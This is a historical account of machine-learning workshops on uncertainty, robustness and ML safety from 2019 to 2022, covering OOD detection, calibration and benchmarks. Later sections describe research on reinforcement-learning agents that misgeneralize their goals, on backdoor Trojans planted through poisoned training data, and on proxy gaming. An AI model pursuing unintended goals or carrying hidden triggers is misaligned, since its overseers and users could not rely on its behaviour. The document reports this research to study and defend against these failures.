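# Dan Hendrycks's workshops on uncertainty, robustness and machine learning safety, 2019 to 2022

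## The research problems and the role of workshops before 2019

Between 2019 and 2022 the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks helped to organize four workshops at two of the field's leading annual conferences. Three were called Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning (UDL) and took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The fourth was the ML Safety Workshop at the 2022 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). These workshops are one-day meetings on a research sub-area that run alongside a large conference, with their own organizers, talks and short papers. The UDL workshops dealt with neural networks that fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from. By 2022 the subject had widened to include existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

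In early 2019 Hendrycks was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. According to his biography for the talk *ML Safety*, he received his bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2018, and his Berkeley advisers were Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. He had already published on uncertainty and robustness, the two topics in the UDL title. He and Kevin Gimpel of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago had proposed a simple method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. He had also created a benchmark for robustness to image corruption with Thomas Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University who later co-organized UDL.

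### Unfamiliar inputs and the softmax baseline

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) give two common causes, an unrepresentative training sample and changes in the world after the sample was collected. The UDL organizers' description of the 2019 ICML workshop gives an extreme example, in which a network trained to classify handwritten digits receives a picture of a cat and labels it, with high confidence, as a digit. Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks and colleagues used the same example again in *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021).

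The arithmetic of a classifier makes this less strange than it sounds. For each class $k$ the network computes a raw score $z_k$, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities of the ten digits must sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Because the exponential grows so fast, modest differences in score become large differences in probability. For example, with three classes and scores of 4, 1 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 91%.

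Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing that an input is unlike the training data, so that nobody relies on the model's answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a method that needs no extra training. It runs the input through an ordinary classifier, uses the largest softmax probability as a familiarity score, and flags the input if the score falls below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also produces more false alarms, so the right balance depends on the application.

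To compare detectors without settling on a threshold, Hendrycks and Gimpel used a measure with the unlovely name of area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It has a plain interpretation. Draw one familiar and one unfamiliar input at random; the AUROC is the probability that the familiar one has the higher score. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. Their digit classifier produced these results:

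| Unfamiliar input | Average top probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white photographs | 87% | 95% |
| Handwritten characters from other alphabets | 86% | 96% |
| Letters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard image set that has cats as one of its ten classes, so the first row closely matches the workshop's example. The classifier gave these photographs an average top probability of 87%, which is far too high for images that were not digits. But real digits usually scored higher, and ranking images by this score told the two apart 95% of the time. The softmax output was therefore useful for sorting inputs, even though it was misleading as a probability.

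The baseline worked less well when the unfamiliar inputs were close to the familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested it on a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, and the AUROC was 61% on weblogs, which they described as atypically close to the training data. The baseline also struggled with harder image sets. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested it on a classifier for 200 kinds of object. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the anomalies, it also flagged 66% of the ordinary images, which is too many for practical use. They then trained the network on a large, varied collection of outliers as well, penalizing it when its predictions for them were far from uniform across the classes. This reduced false alarms to 14%, even though the test used kinds of anomaly that the network had not seen in training.

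The baseline nevertheless remained in use. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the method as still nontrivial to beat. Hendrycks co-authored that survey, so it is not an independent assessment. But engineers with no stake in the matter also used the method. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) includes it among three detectors for spotting new kinds of industrial fault.

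Hendrycks's work linked these detection problems to safety from the start. In their 2016 paper, he and Gimpel wrote that estimating when a model is in error is "of great concern to AI Safety", and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from the same year. Their example of harm, though, was a missed medical diagnosis.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the predictions by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

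$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share correct and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average confidence. If a model makes 100 predictions in total, all at 90% confidence, and gets 70 right, the gap is 20 points and the ECE is 0.20. If it then makes another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the ECE drops to 0.10, because half the predictions are now in a bin with no gap.

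A model with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. A model that assigned each digit a probability of 10% for every image would be perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set but could not tell the digits apart. Calibration also differs from OOD detection. In the table above, the digit classifier was extremely overconfident on photographs but still separated them well from digits.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were overconfident, whereas a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated. They explained that a large network can classify nearly all of its training examples correctly and then keep reducing its training loss by becoming more confident. They also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which rescales all the raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. But Guo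 and colleagues assumed that the held-out data and the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. That assumption fails under distribution shift, which is when users most need reliable confidence estimates. In June 2019, the month of the first UDL workshop at ICML, Ovadia and colleagues published what was, by their account, the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift.

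### Corruption and attack

Sometimes an image shows a familiar kind of object but is degraded by fog, motion blur or heavy compression. A person would still recognize the object, so a model should ideally classify it correctly rather than just give a warning. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced a test of this ability, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and asked researchers not to train on the corrupted images.

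Hendrycks and Dietterich's main finding was that ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy as the older AlexNet when images were corrupted. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, a drop of 45%. Error on corrupted images, measured relative to AlexNet, fell by only 23%, and most of that improvement came from better recognition in general.

Adversarial robustness is a stricter demand: correct behavior on inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause errors. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with a change too small for people to notice that nevertheless flips the network's answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how to produce such changes quickly, and traced the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks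 respond to their inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two kinds of robustness side by side:

$$\text{corruption: } \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\bigl[P(f(c(x)) = y)\bigr] \qquad \text{adversarial: } \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

In both, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the true label of image $x$. The left-hand quantity is an average over corruptions $c$ of the kind that nature and cameras produce, while the right-hand quantity is the worst case over every change $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$. A network can do well on the average and still do terribly in the worst case. By 2019, as Hendrycks and Dietterich complained, "robustness" in the literature had often come to mean only the worst case. New attacks also tended to defeat new defenses quickly. Adversarial examples are still a problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)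 is recent work on them.

### How a conference workshop works

The communities working on these problems overlapped only in part, and a workshop is one of the easier ways to bring such communities together. For ICML 2019, the workshop chairs, Arthur Gretton and Honglak Lee, took two-page proposals until January 31 and promised answers by February 20. A committee of 19 researchers helped judge the proposals. The nine criteria included the novelty of the topic, the speakers already confirmed, the organizers' expertise and the room left for posters and discussion. NeurIPS accepted 51 of 111 workshop proposals that year, Packt Hub reported. Competition has since increased, and for 2026 NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454.

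Organizers whose proposals are accepted then publish a call for papers. The call for the 2019 ICML workshop on uncertainty and robustness asked for papers of up to four pages by April 30 and promised decisions by May 15. Workshop papers are not expected to get the same scrutiny as main conference papers. In their guide for organizers, *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted*, McAllister and Gal (2023) treat review as optional and put the usual acceptance rate at 50 to 90%. They advise accepting a fresh idea even when its experiments are weak. Most accepted papers are presented as posters and a few as short talks, and invited talks fill much of the rest of the day.

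Workshop papers are usually "non-archival", meaning that the workshop publishes no formal proceedings and authors can submit the same work to a conference or journal afterwards. The UDL organizers' *Call for Papers* for 2020 also admitted work that had recently appeared elsewhere. In 2019, by contrast, the NeurIPS chairs barred work already published at machine learning conferences. Crediting a workshop with results is therefore difficult, because an influential paper on its list may have benefited from comments there or may have gained nothing from the workshop.

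Organizers control a workshop's framing. They write the description, list the topics, choose the speakers, recruit the reviewers and decide which papers get a talk. If they find sponsors, they can also offer prizes or travel money, as the 2019 UDL organizers did with funds from Google and DeepMind. The conference sets the date, venue and rooms; when the 2019 call went out, the organizers did not yet know which of two days they would have. Organizers also cannot control what people submit. At NeurIPS, they may not give talks at their own workshop, though they may give a brief introduction or moderate a panel. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022*, by Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, kept this rule for the year of the ML Safety Workshop. ICML's call for 2019 contained no such ban.

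### The 2018 workshop on uncertainty in deep learning

Other researchers started the UDL series before Hendrycks. On August 10, 2018, a workshop named Uncertainty in Deep Learning met at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a smaller and more specialized meeting than ICML. UAI's *Workshops* lists four organizers: Andrew Wilson of Cornell, Balaji Lakshminarayanan of DeepMind, Dustin Tran of Columbia and Google, and Matt Hoffman of Google. They aimed to treat uncertainty rigorously, and their topics leaned toward probabilistic modeling. The list included calibration, robustness to distribution shift, Bayesian neural networks (which keep a probability distribution over their weights to represent uncertainty), Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimization, but not adversarial attacks or image corruption.

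The Uncertainty in Deep Learning workshop's *Schedule* lists five invited speakers. Sergey Levine spoke on robustness, uncertainty and safety in reinforcement learning, and Volodymyr Kuleshov on calibration. Rich Caruana, a co-author of the 2005 study that had found neural networks well calibrated, warned against deploying models that nobody can interpret. Yingzhen Li (not the Yixuan Li who co-organized later UDL workshops) and Zoubin Ghahramani gave the other two invited talks. The program also included six short contributed talks, a panel and two poster sessions. Of the 26 titles in the workshop's *Accepted Papers*, only one mentions adversarial training and none mentions OOD detection.

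Hendrycks is not listed among the 2018 workshop's organizers or speakers, or on any of its accepted papers. He may have attended, but no record shows that he had a role. Lakshminarayanan provided the continuity, as the only one of the four 2018 organizers on the 2019 team. His biography in Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek, *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, presents the 2018, 2019 and 2020 workshops as a single series.

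The word "safety" was also already in use at such meetings. On the same day, UAI hosted a workshop named Safety, Risk and Uncertainty in RL (reinforcement learning). Its six organizers, who included Emma Brunskill and Joelle Pineau, wanted to discuss agents that avoid uncertain outcomes to protect themselves and their surroundings.

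## The ICML workshops on uncertainty and robustness, 2019 to 2021

The series moved to ICML in 2019 and added "robustness" to its title. Researchers who studied attacks and corrupted images joined the specialists in probabilistic modeling who had dominated the 2018 meeting. Four people helped organize all three ICML workshops: Hendrycks, Lakshminarayanan, Dietterich and Yixuan (Sharon) Li, who moved from Facebook AI to the University of Wisconsin–Madison during this period.

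| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and place | June 14, Long Beach, California | July 17, online | July 23, online |
| Other organizers | Justin Gilmer | Jasper Snoek | Jasper Snoek, Silvia Chiappa, Sebastian Nowozin |
| Invited speakers | Max Welling, Kilian Weinberger, Suchi Saria, Dawn Song, Terrance Boult | Matthias Hein, Finale Doshi-Velez, Percy Liang, Raquel Urtasun, Justin Gilmer | Dustin Tran, Alec Radford, Shiori Sagawa, Nazneen Rajani, Jinwoo Shin |
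| Panelists | Welling, Weinberger, Boult, Song | Not named in the program | Chelsea Finn, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Yarin Gal, Uri Shalit |
| Papers | About 50 | 140 | 108 |

The 2019 workshop's size is estimated from ICML's workshop book (2019), which lists 45 presenters for a 50-minute spotlight session and six longer talks. For 2020, ICML's *Poster Session* lists 140 posters, and the 2021 workshop's *Accepted Papers* has 108 entries. The 2018 workshop had 26. Going online probably helped the workshop grow, since virtual posters need no wall space and presenters didn't have to travel.

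The records show little about how the organizers divided the work. Li welcomed the participants in 2019 and 2020, and Lakshminarayanan did so in 2021. Lakshminarayanan also emailed the 2020 *Call for Papers* to a machine learning mailing list and later announced an extended deadline. Dietterich moderated the panels in 2019 and 2021. The programs list no talk or session by Hendrycks, but they also don't list most of an organizer's work, such as finding speakers and choosing papers. He was the only PhD student on the team. His name is on only one of the 140 posters of 2020 and none of the 108 papers of 2021.

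### The three calls for papers

All three calls use the example of the digit classifier that confidently labels cats as digits, and cite self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis as uses that need well-calibrated uncertainty. They differ in the research problems they list. In 2019 the organizers asked for ways to cope with changed inputs, better confidence estimates, robustness to "adversarial and non-adversarial corruptions", and applications. The 2019 call also listed "Security" among its topics.

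The organizers dropped that line in 2020 and added benchmarks for distribution shift. They wanted datasets and protocols for measuring how models perform when the data change, and listed "temporal, geographical, hardware, adversarial, and image-quality" changes. That June, Hendrycks and 12 co-authors released test sets covering most of the same list, which suggests but doesn't prove that he helped write it.

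Causal mechanisms were added to the workshop's topics in 2021. The idea is that a model that recognizes cows by the grass around them will fail to recognize one on a beach, but a model that has learned what makes something a cow should still succeed. The organizers published two versions of the topic. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wrote on the conference's page of causal mechanisms that "can guarantee robustness", while the version on ICML's 2021 workshop site mentioned only improving it, which is a safer claim.

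The organizers' stated aim also changed, from models that "reliably predict" in open environments in 2019 and 2020 to models "safely deployed" there in 2021. The new wording may not reflect a new focus, since the examples of cars and clinics stayed the same and safety had been on the program from the start. Saria's 2019 keynote was about the "safety challenges" of black-box predictors. None of the three calls mentions existential risk, and "safety" meant roughly what it means for a car or a medical device.

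### 2019: confidence far from the training data

Half of the six contributed talks in 2019 were about Bayesian neural networks, continuing an interest from 2018. Jiayu Yao reported that widely used measures of quality were misleading in a comparison of 10 common methods for approximating these networks. Andrew Foong showed that one popular approximation is badly overconfident in the gap between two clusters of data. In a keynote, Weinberger, a co-author of the 2017 calibration study by Guo and colleagues, argued that miscalibration is easy to fix but that calibration is hard to reconcile with fairness. He said a calibrated classifier can equalize at most one kind of error, such as the rate of false negatives, across population groups.

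Maksym Andriushchenko gave the talk closest to the example of the cat and the digits. It was about how networks built from a common component called the ReLU make very confident predictions even on inputs far from their training data. The talk was a short version of a conference paper he had written with Matthias Hein and Julian Bitterwolf.

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network built from such units and ordinary linear layers is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by an ever larger number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward in a straight line, and because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.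 From there on, the gap between the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$f_i(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + (a_i - a_j)$$

where $v_i$ and $a_i$ are the slope and offset of class $i$ in that last region. Unless the slopes happen to agree in the direction of $x$, the gap grows without limit, and the softmax turns it into a confidence that approaches 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that this happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in any region.

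Suppose there are two classes, whose scores differ by 1 at some input. The softmax gives the leading class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. If the gap grows in proportion to the input, scaling the input up fivefold raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. The scaling adds no evidence for that class and only moves the input further from the training data. Temperature scaling, the standard repair for calibration, doesn't help much, because if every score is divided by 2, the confidence still reaches 99.3% at ten times the original input instead of five.

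Images can't be scaled indefinitely, because pixel values have a maximum. For such bounded inputs, the talk presented a training method that generates noise images, searches near each one for the version that makes the network most confident, and penalizes that confidence. According to the abstract, this greatly reduced confidence far from the training data while leaving the test error about the same as with standard training. But the method only lowers confidence in the regions it searches, so it provides no general guarantee.

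The Bayesians had another remedy. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), Agustinus Kristiadi, Hein and Philipp Hennig showed that it can be enough to keep a probability distribution over the weights of the last layer. The uncertainty about the score gap then grows along with the gap itself. If the gap has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, a common approximation puts the confidence at

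$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If the gap of 1 in the example above has a standard deviation of 1, and both grow with the input, confidence starts at 70%, reaches 82% when the input is five times as large, and never exceeds about 83%. That is still high for an input unlike anything in the training data, though much better than certainty.

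Large language models usually normalize their internal activations, which prevents this runaway, but they still make confident errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues traced these errors partly to tests that give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance.

### 2020: one word for many kinds of robustness

The pandemic moved ICML's 2020 Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL) online. Gilmer left the organizing team but gave a keynote on why adversarial examples feel like bugs. In the other keynotes, Hein spoke on reliable machine learning, Doshi-Velez on Bayesian methods, Liang on trade-offs between robustness and accuracy, and Urtasun on self-driving. Francesco Croce gave a short talk on AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks for testing defenses. When he and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, all but one proved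 less robust than their creators had reported.

Poster 16 was Hendrycks's own: *The Many Faces of Robustness*, with Gilmer, Song and Steinhardt among the co-authors. It took up a dispute about tests like ImageNet-C, which corrupt ordinary photographs by computer. Critics suspected that success on such artificial corruptions said little about changes that occur in the real world. To find out, Hendrycks and his co-authors assembled new test sets from real images:

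- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery and toys.
- StreetView StoreFronts has photographs of businesses and varies the year, the camera and the country.
- DeepFashion Remixed has photographs of clothing and varies the size of the garment, the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of the garment is hidden.

A later version of the paper added a set of photographs with real blur. The team also proposed DeepAugment, a new way to alter training images. It passes each picture through a network designed to compress or sharpen images, after randomly changing that network's weights and internal signals. The resulting picture is recognizable but has strange distortions that nobody designed by hand. The team combined DeepAugment with AugMix, a method that blends several altered copies of an image. Hendrycks, Gilmer and Lakshminarayanan had published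 AugMix with colleagues in December 2019.

The results on ImageNet-R show how hard the new images were, and what helped:

| Model | Error on ordinary images of the same 200 classes | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 10 times as much labeled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

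The combined augmentations cut the error on renditions by more than 10 points while leaving the error on ordinary images almost unchanged. On the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C, where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better, they brought ResNet-50's score from 76.7 down to 53.6. So progress on artificial corruptions could carry over to real images, at least when the real images differed in texture and fine detail. But storefronts in France were much harder than the North American ones in the training set, and none of the methods helped much there. No method the team tried improved robustness consistently across the test sets. They advised against treating robustness as a single quantity and recommended testing on several shifts at once.

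The next poster, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of tests. Taori's natural shifts included newly collected photographs of the same classes and frames from videos, in which texture changes far less than it does between a photograph and an embroidery. The two groups also measured robustness differently. Taori and colleagues credited a method only if it beat what the model's accuracy on ordinary images would predict, so a larger model that simply did better on everything got no credit.

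Taori's group did find that training on larger and more varied data tended to help. Radford, of OpenAI, presented strong evidence for this at the 2021 workshop, where he spoke about CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. In the CLIP paper, he and his colleagues compared it with a conventional ResNet-101. Both classified 76.2% of standard ImageNet photographs correctly, but on ImageNet-R the ResNet got 37.7% and CLIP got 88.9%. The different kind of training data gained about 50 points on a test where augmentation had gained 10.

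Success at that scale made the old tests harder to interpret. *LAION-C* (2025) noted that training sets taken from the web already contain many blurred and compressed images, so ImageNet-C's corruptions are now familiar to models trained on those sets. The paper introduced six new kinds of distortion and found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers.

### 2021: capable agents that pursue the wrong goal

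By 2021 detection had become one of the workshop's main subjects. More than 20 of the 108 accepted titles concern the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD), anomalous or novel inputs, whereas none of the 2018 titles mentioned OOD detection. Some of the 2021 titles are skeptical. One is a question about whether Bayesian neural networks are "intrinsically good" at the task, and another describes detection methods as inconsistent across datasets.

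The argument about natural shifts also continued. In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller, Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, on suitably transformed axes. For many shifts, including those in satellite photographs, wildlife pictures and new versions of standard image sets, the points fell close to a straight line. A model's ordinary accuracy therefore predicted its accuracy after the shift, whatever its architecture or training time. The pattern failed for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue images from different hospitals. It may also depend as much on the tests as on the models. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argued that a benchmark on which the line holds is a poor test of whether a model relies on misleading correlations, because such reliance should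 break the pattern.

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and three colleagues, was about agents that remain skillful in a new setting but use their skill to pursue the wrong goal. Most of the work at these workshops was instead about models that perform badly on unfamiliar data.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. The agents learned to play by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a reward, in this case for getting the coin. They trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still jumped over pits and dodged enemies easily, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin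 and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in training, so training had not favored the intended goal.

The researchers could not have seen this from a falling score alone, since an agent that dies in the first pit also misses the coin. They had to separate runs in which the agent did not reach the end from those in which it reached the end without the coin. They found similar behavior in other games. In one, a mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. In another, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce and learned to grab every key it could. When keys became plentiful, it collected far more than it could use.

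Such an agent may not have a goal at all. "Always run right" might be a mere habit, and the experiment with the coin can't show which it is. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because the behavior is competent and unwanted either way. The failure in CoinRun was also easy to reduce. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made it much rarer. But that works only if the designers already know which two goals their training has confused. This is obvious in a game with one coin, but the possible confusions would be much harder to list for a system that does many kinds of work.

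This poster came closest to the concerns of researchers who worried about advanced AI. Those researchers had already discussed, mostly in theory, the possibility that a trained system might acquire a goal other than the intended one. Koch, Langosco and colleagues presented their experiments as the first explicit demonstrations. Langosco and colleagues published an extended version at the main ICML conference in 2022, using the term "goal misgeneralization", which became the standard name. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a remedy: training the agent on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score, which picks out the rare levels where the intended and unintended goals conflict. In small grid worlds, this prevented goal misgeneralization more often than training on random levels did, but not always.

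## The NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop of 2022

In September 2021, two months after the third UDL workshop, Hendrycks published a research agenda with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* covered more than unfamiliar inputs and misplaced confidence, dividing safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. These four areas became the topics of the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022.

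### The four areas of ML safety

| Area | Aim | A concrete problem | Place in the UDL workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attacks and highly unusual situations | A trading program meets a market crash unlike any in its records | Central from 2019 |
| Monitoring | Detect anomalies, misuse and unexpected functions | A network has a hidden trigger that changes its answers | Anomaly detection was central, hidden triggers were largely new |
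| Alignment | Build models that pursue human values, which are hard to specify | A system scores well on a measure of success but defeats its purpose | Largely new, though the CoinRun poster of 2021 came close |
| Systemic safety | Use machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle AI systems | Officials need reliable forecasts of a conflict or a pandemic | New |

Robustness changed least, although Hendrycks now emphasized rare events with extreme consequences more. These are harder to study than fog or motion blur, because a researcher can add fog to 50,000 photographs but has few market crashes to learn from, and the next crash may not resemble them.

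Monitoring included the UDL work on detecting unfamiliar inputs and added inspection of the model itself. One of its problems is the Trojan, a hidden function planted in a network. Suppose an attacker slips some pictures with a small yellow sticker into the training data and gives them all the same wrong label. The network learns to give that label whenever the sticker appears and otherwise behaves normally. Ordinary test images have no stickers, so the network passes its tests. An OOD detector might also miss the sticker, because it appeared in the training data. A separate competition at NeurIPS 2022 offered $50,000 for ways of finding Trojans designed to be hard to detect.

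Alignment includes the problem of proxy gaming. A video site may want satisfied viewers but train its recommendation system to maximize hours watched, because hours are easy to count. Satisfaction and hours watched probably rise together at first. As the system gets better at increasing hours, it may find videos that people watch compulsively and regret. Unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself is wrong, and a more capable system can make the result worse.

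Some parts of the agenda were more ready for experiments than others. Writing on a forum as Dan H, Hendrycks said that honest AI and proxy gaming were easier to work on than "value clarification" (roughly, using AI to help people better understand their own values).

The fourth area was the least settled, and Hendrycks and colleagues had called it "external safety" in an earlier version of the agenda. It covers cyberdefense, cooperation between AI systems, and tools that help institutions make decisions. Forecasting is an example of how researchers could turn this broad aim into a measurable task. The ML Safety Newsletter, which Hendrycks ran, advertised a forecasting competition with $625,000 in prizes and gave the sample question of whether North Korea would launch a missile with a range of at least 10,000 kilometers before January 1, 2023. Because such questions have definite answers,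 researchers can score a model's forecasts as they score its labels for photographs.

The old UDL topics also had new uses. Another contest in the same issue offered $100,000 for better estimates of moral uncertainty, which is the calibration problem applied to ethical judgments instead of images. A model that can tell when a situation is morally ambiguous could act cautiously or call in a human operator.

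### The appeal to mainstream researchers

Hendrycks wrote in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the agenda that its purpose was to make the case for safety to the broader machine learning research community. In *MLSN 3 NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup*, he described his own ML Safety Newsletter as part of a "larger community building effort" and said he had designed it to be "palatable" to that same community. The newsletter covered empirical papers, which researchers could judge by familiar standards whatever they thought about the long-term future.

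In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside developed the strategy in a series of posts called "Pragmatic AI Safety". "A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field" explained the research community and its habits to readers who worried about AI but did not work in machine learning. "Open Problems in AI X-Risk" explained how technical problems like those in the 2021 agenda bear on existential risk. In a third post, they urged researchers to work on tractable safety problems without speeding up AI capabilities.

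The practical argument for this approach is that the people who train AI systems mostly come from the general machine learning community, and a safety method they ignore won't protect anyone. That community also has far more researchers than the groups then studying existential risk. But a problem that is easy to measure isn't always the most important one, and researchers who join for the benchmarks may never take up the harder questions. The workshop tried to address this by accepting ordinary technical papers and paying their authors extra to discuss existential risk.

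### Organizers and program

Hendrycks had finished his PhD by then. His biography describes him as director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does safety research and tries to expand the field. NeurIPS lists Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Steinhardt and Carlini as the organizers. Of the five, only Hendrycks had also organized UDL, though Song had spoken at the 2019 UDL workshop. Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had experience with an earlier workshop of this kind.

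The workshop met online on December 9, 2022, a week after the in-person workshops in New Orleans. About a quarter of that year's NeurIPS workshops were virtual. NeurIPS scheduled poster sessions for the morning and afternoon, and a live panel discussion "with the Invited Speakers". The recording, NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022), lists Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh. Sharon Li had worked with Hendrycks as an organizer of the earlier UDL series. Bo Li studies attacks on machine learning systems. Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford, gave a talk called *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022).

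Other workshops at the same conference also covered UDL's subjects. Shiori Sagawa and Chelsea Finn, who had both taken part in UDL in 2021, helped to organize one on distribution shifts. Sharon Li co-organized another on robustness in models of sequences such as text. Bo Li co-organized a workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, which met on the same day as the ML Safety Workshop. Researchers could therefore send a paper on robustness to several workshops, but only the ML Safety Workshop offered money for explaining how the work related to human extinction.

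The organizers presented the event differently to different audiences. In their official description for NeurIPS, they mentioned "long-term and long-tail safety risks" but not existential risk, and explained systemic safety through cyberattacks, cooperation and the decisions of public servants. In an announcement for readers already interested in AI risk, they mentioned existential risk in the second sentence and included topics such as corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Both descriptions fit the program, but a NeurIPS attendee who read only the official one could have taken the workshop for a broader version of UDL.

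### Prizes for discussing existential risk

The organizers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained how their research related to existential risk from AI. The newsletter described the second half slightly more broadly, as covering "catastrophic or existential risks", and gave a submission deadline of September 30. To qualify, authors had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or with strategies for reducing it, and could not just add a closing sentence about the importance of safety.

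Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika had published a guide to such analyses that June, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Its appendices describe speculative hazards, list research directions, and end with a questionnaire called an X-Risk Sheet for authors to fill in about their own papers. Authors must first explain how their work is supposed to reduce existential risk, naming the hazards or failures it would affect, directly or indirectly, and describing a future situation in which it would help. They must also say whether their results depend on strong assumptions or on reliable human supervision, and whether competition might lead developers to abandon the method.

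The second part of the sheet covers the balance between safety and general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire. For example, a technique that makes a language model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which may bring forward the systems people worry about. Authors filling in the sheet are therefore asked how their work could hasten the risks, and whether it improves safety more than general ability. Taori and colleagues had applied a similar standard to robustness in 2020.

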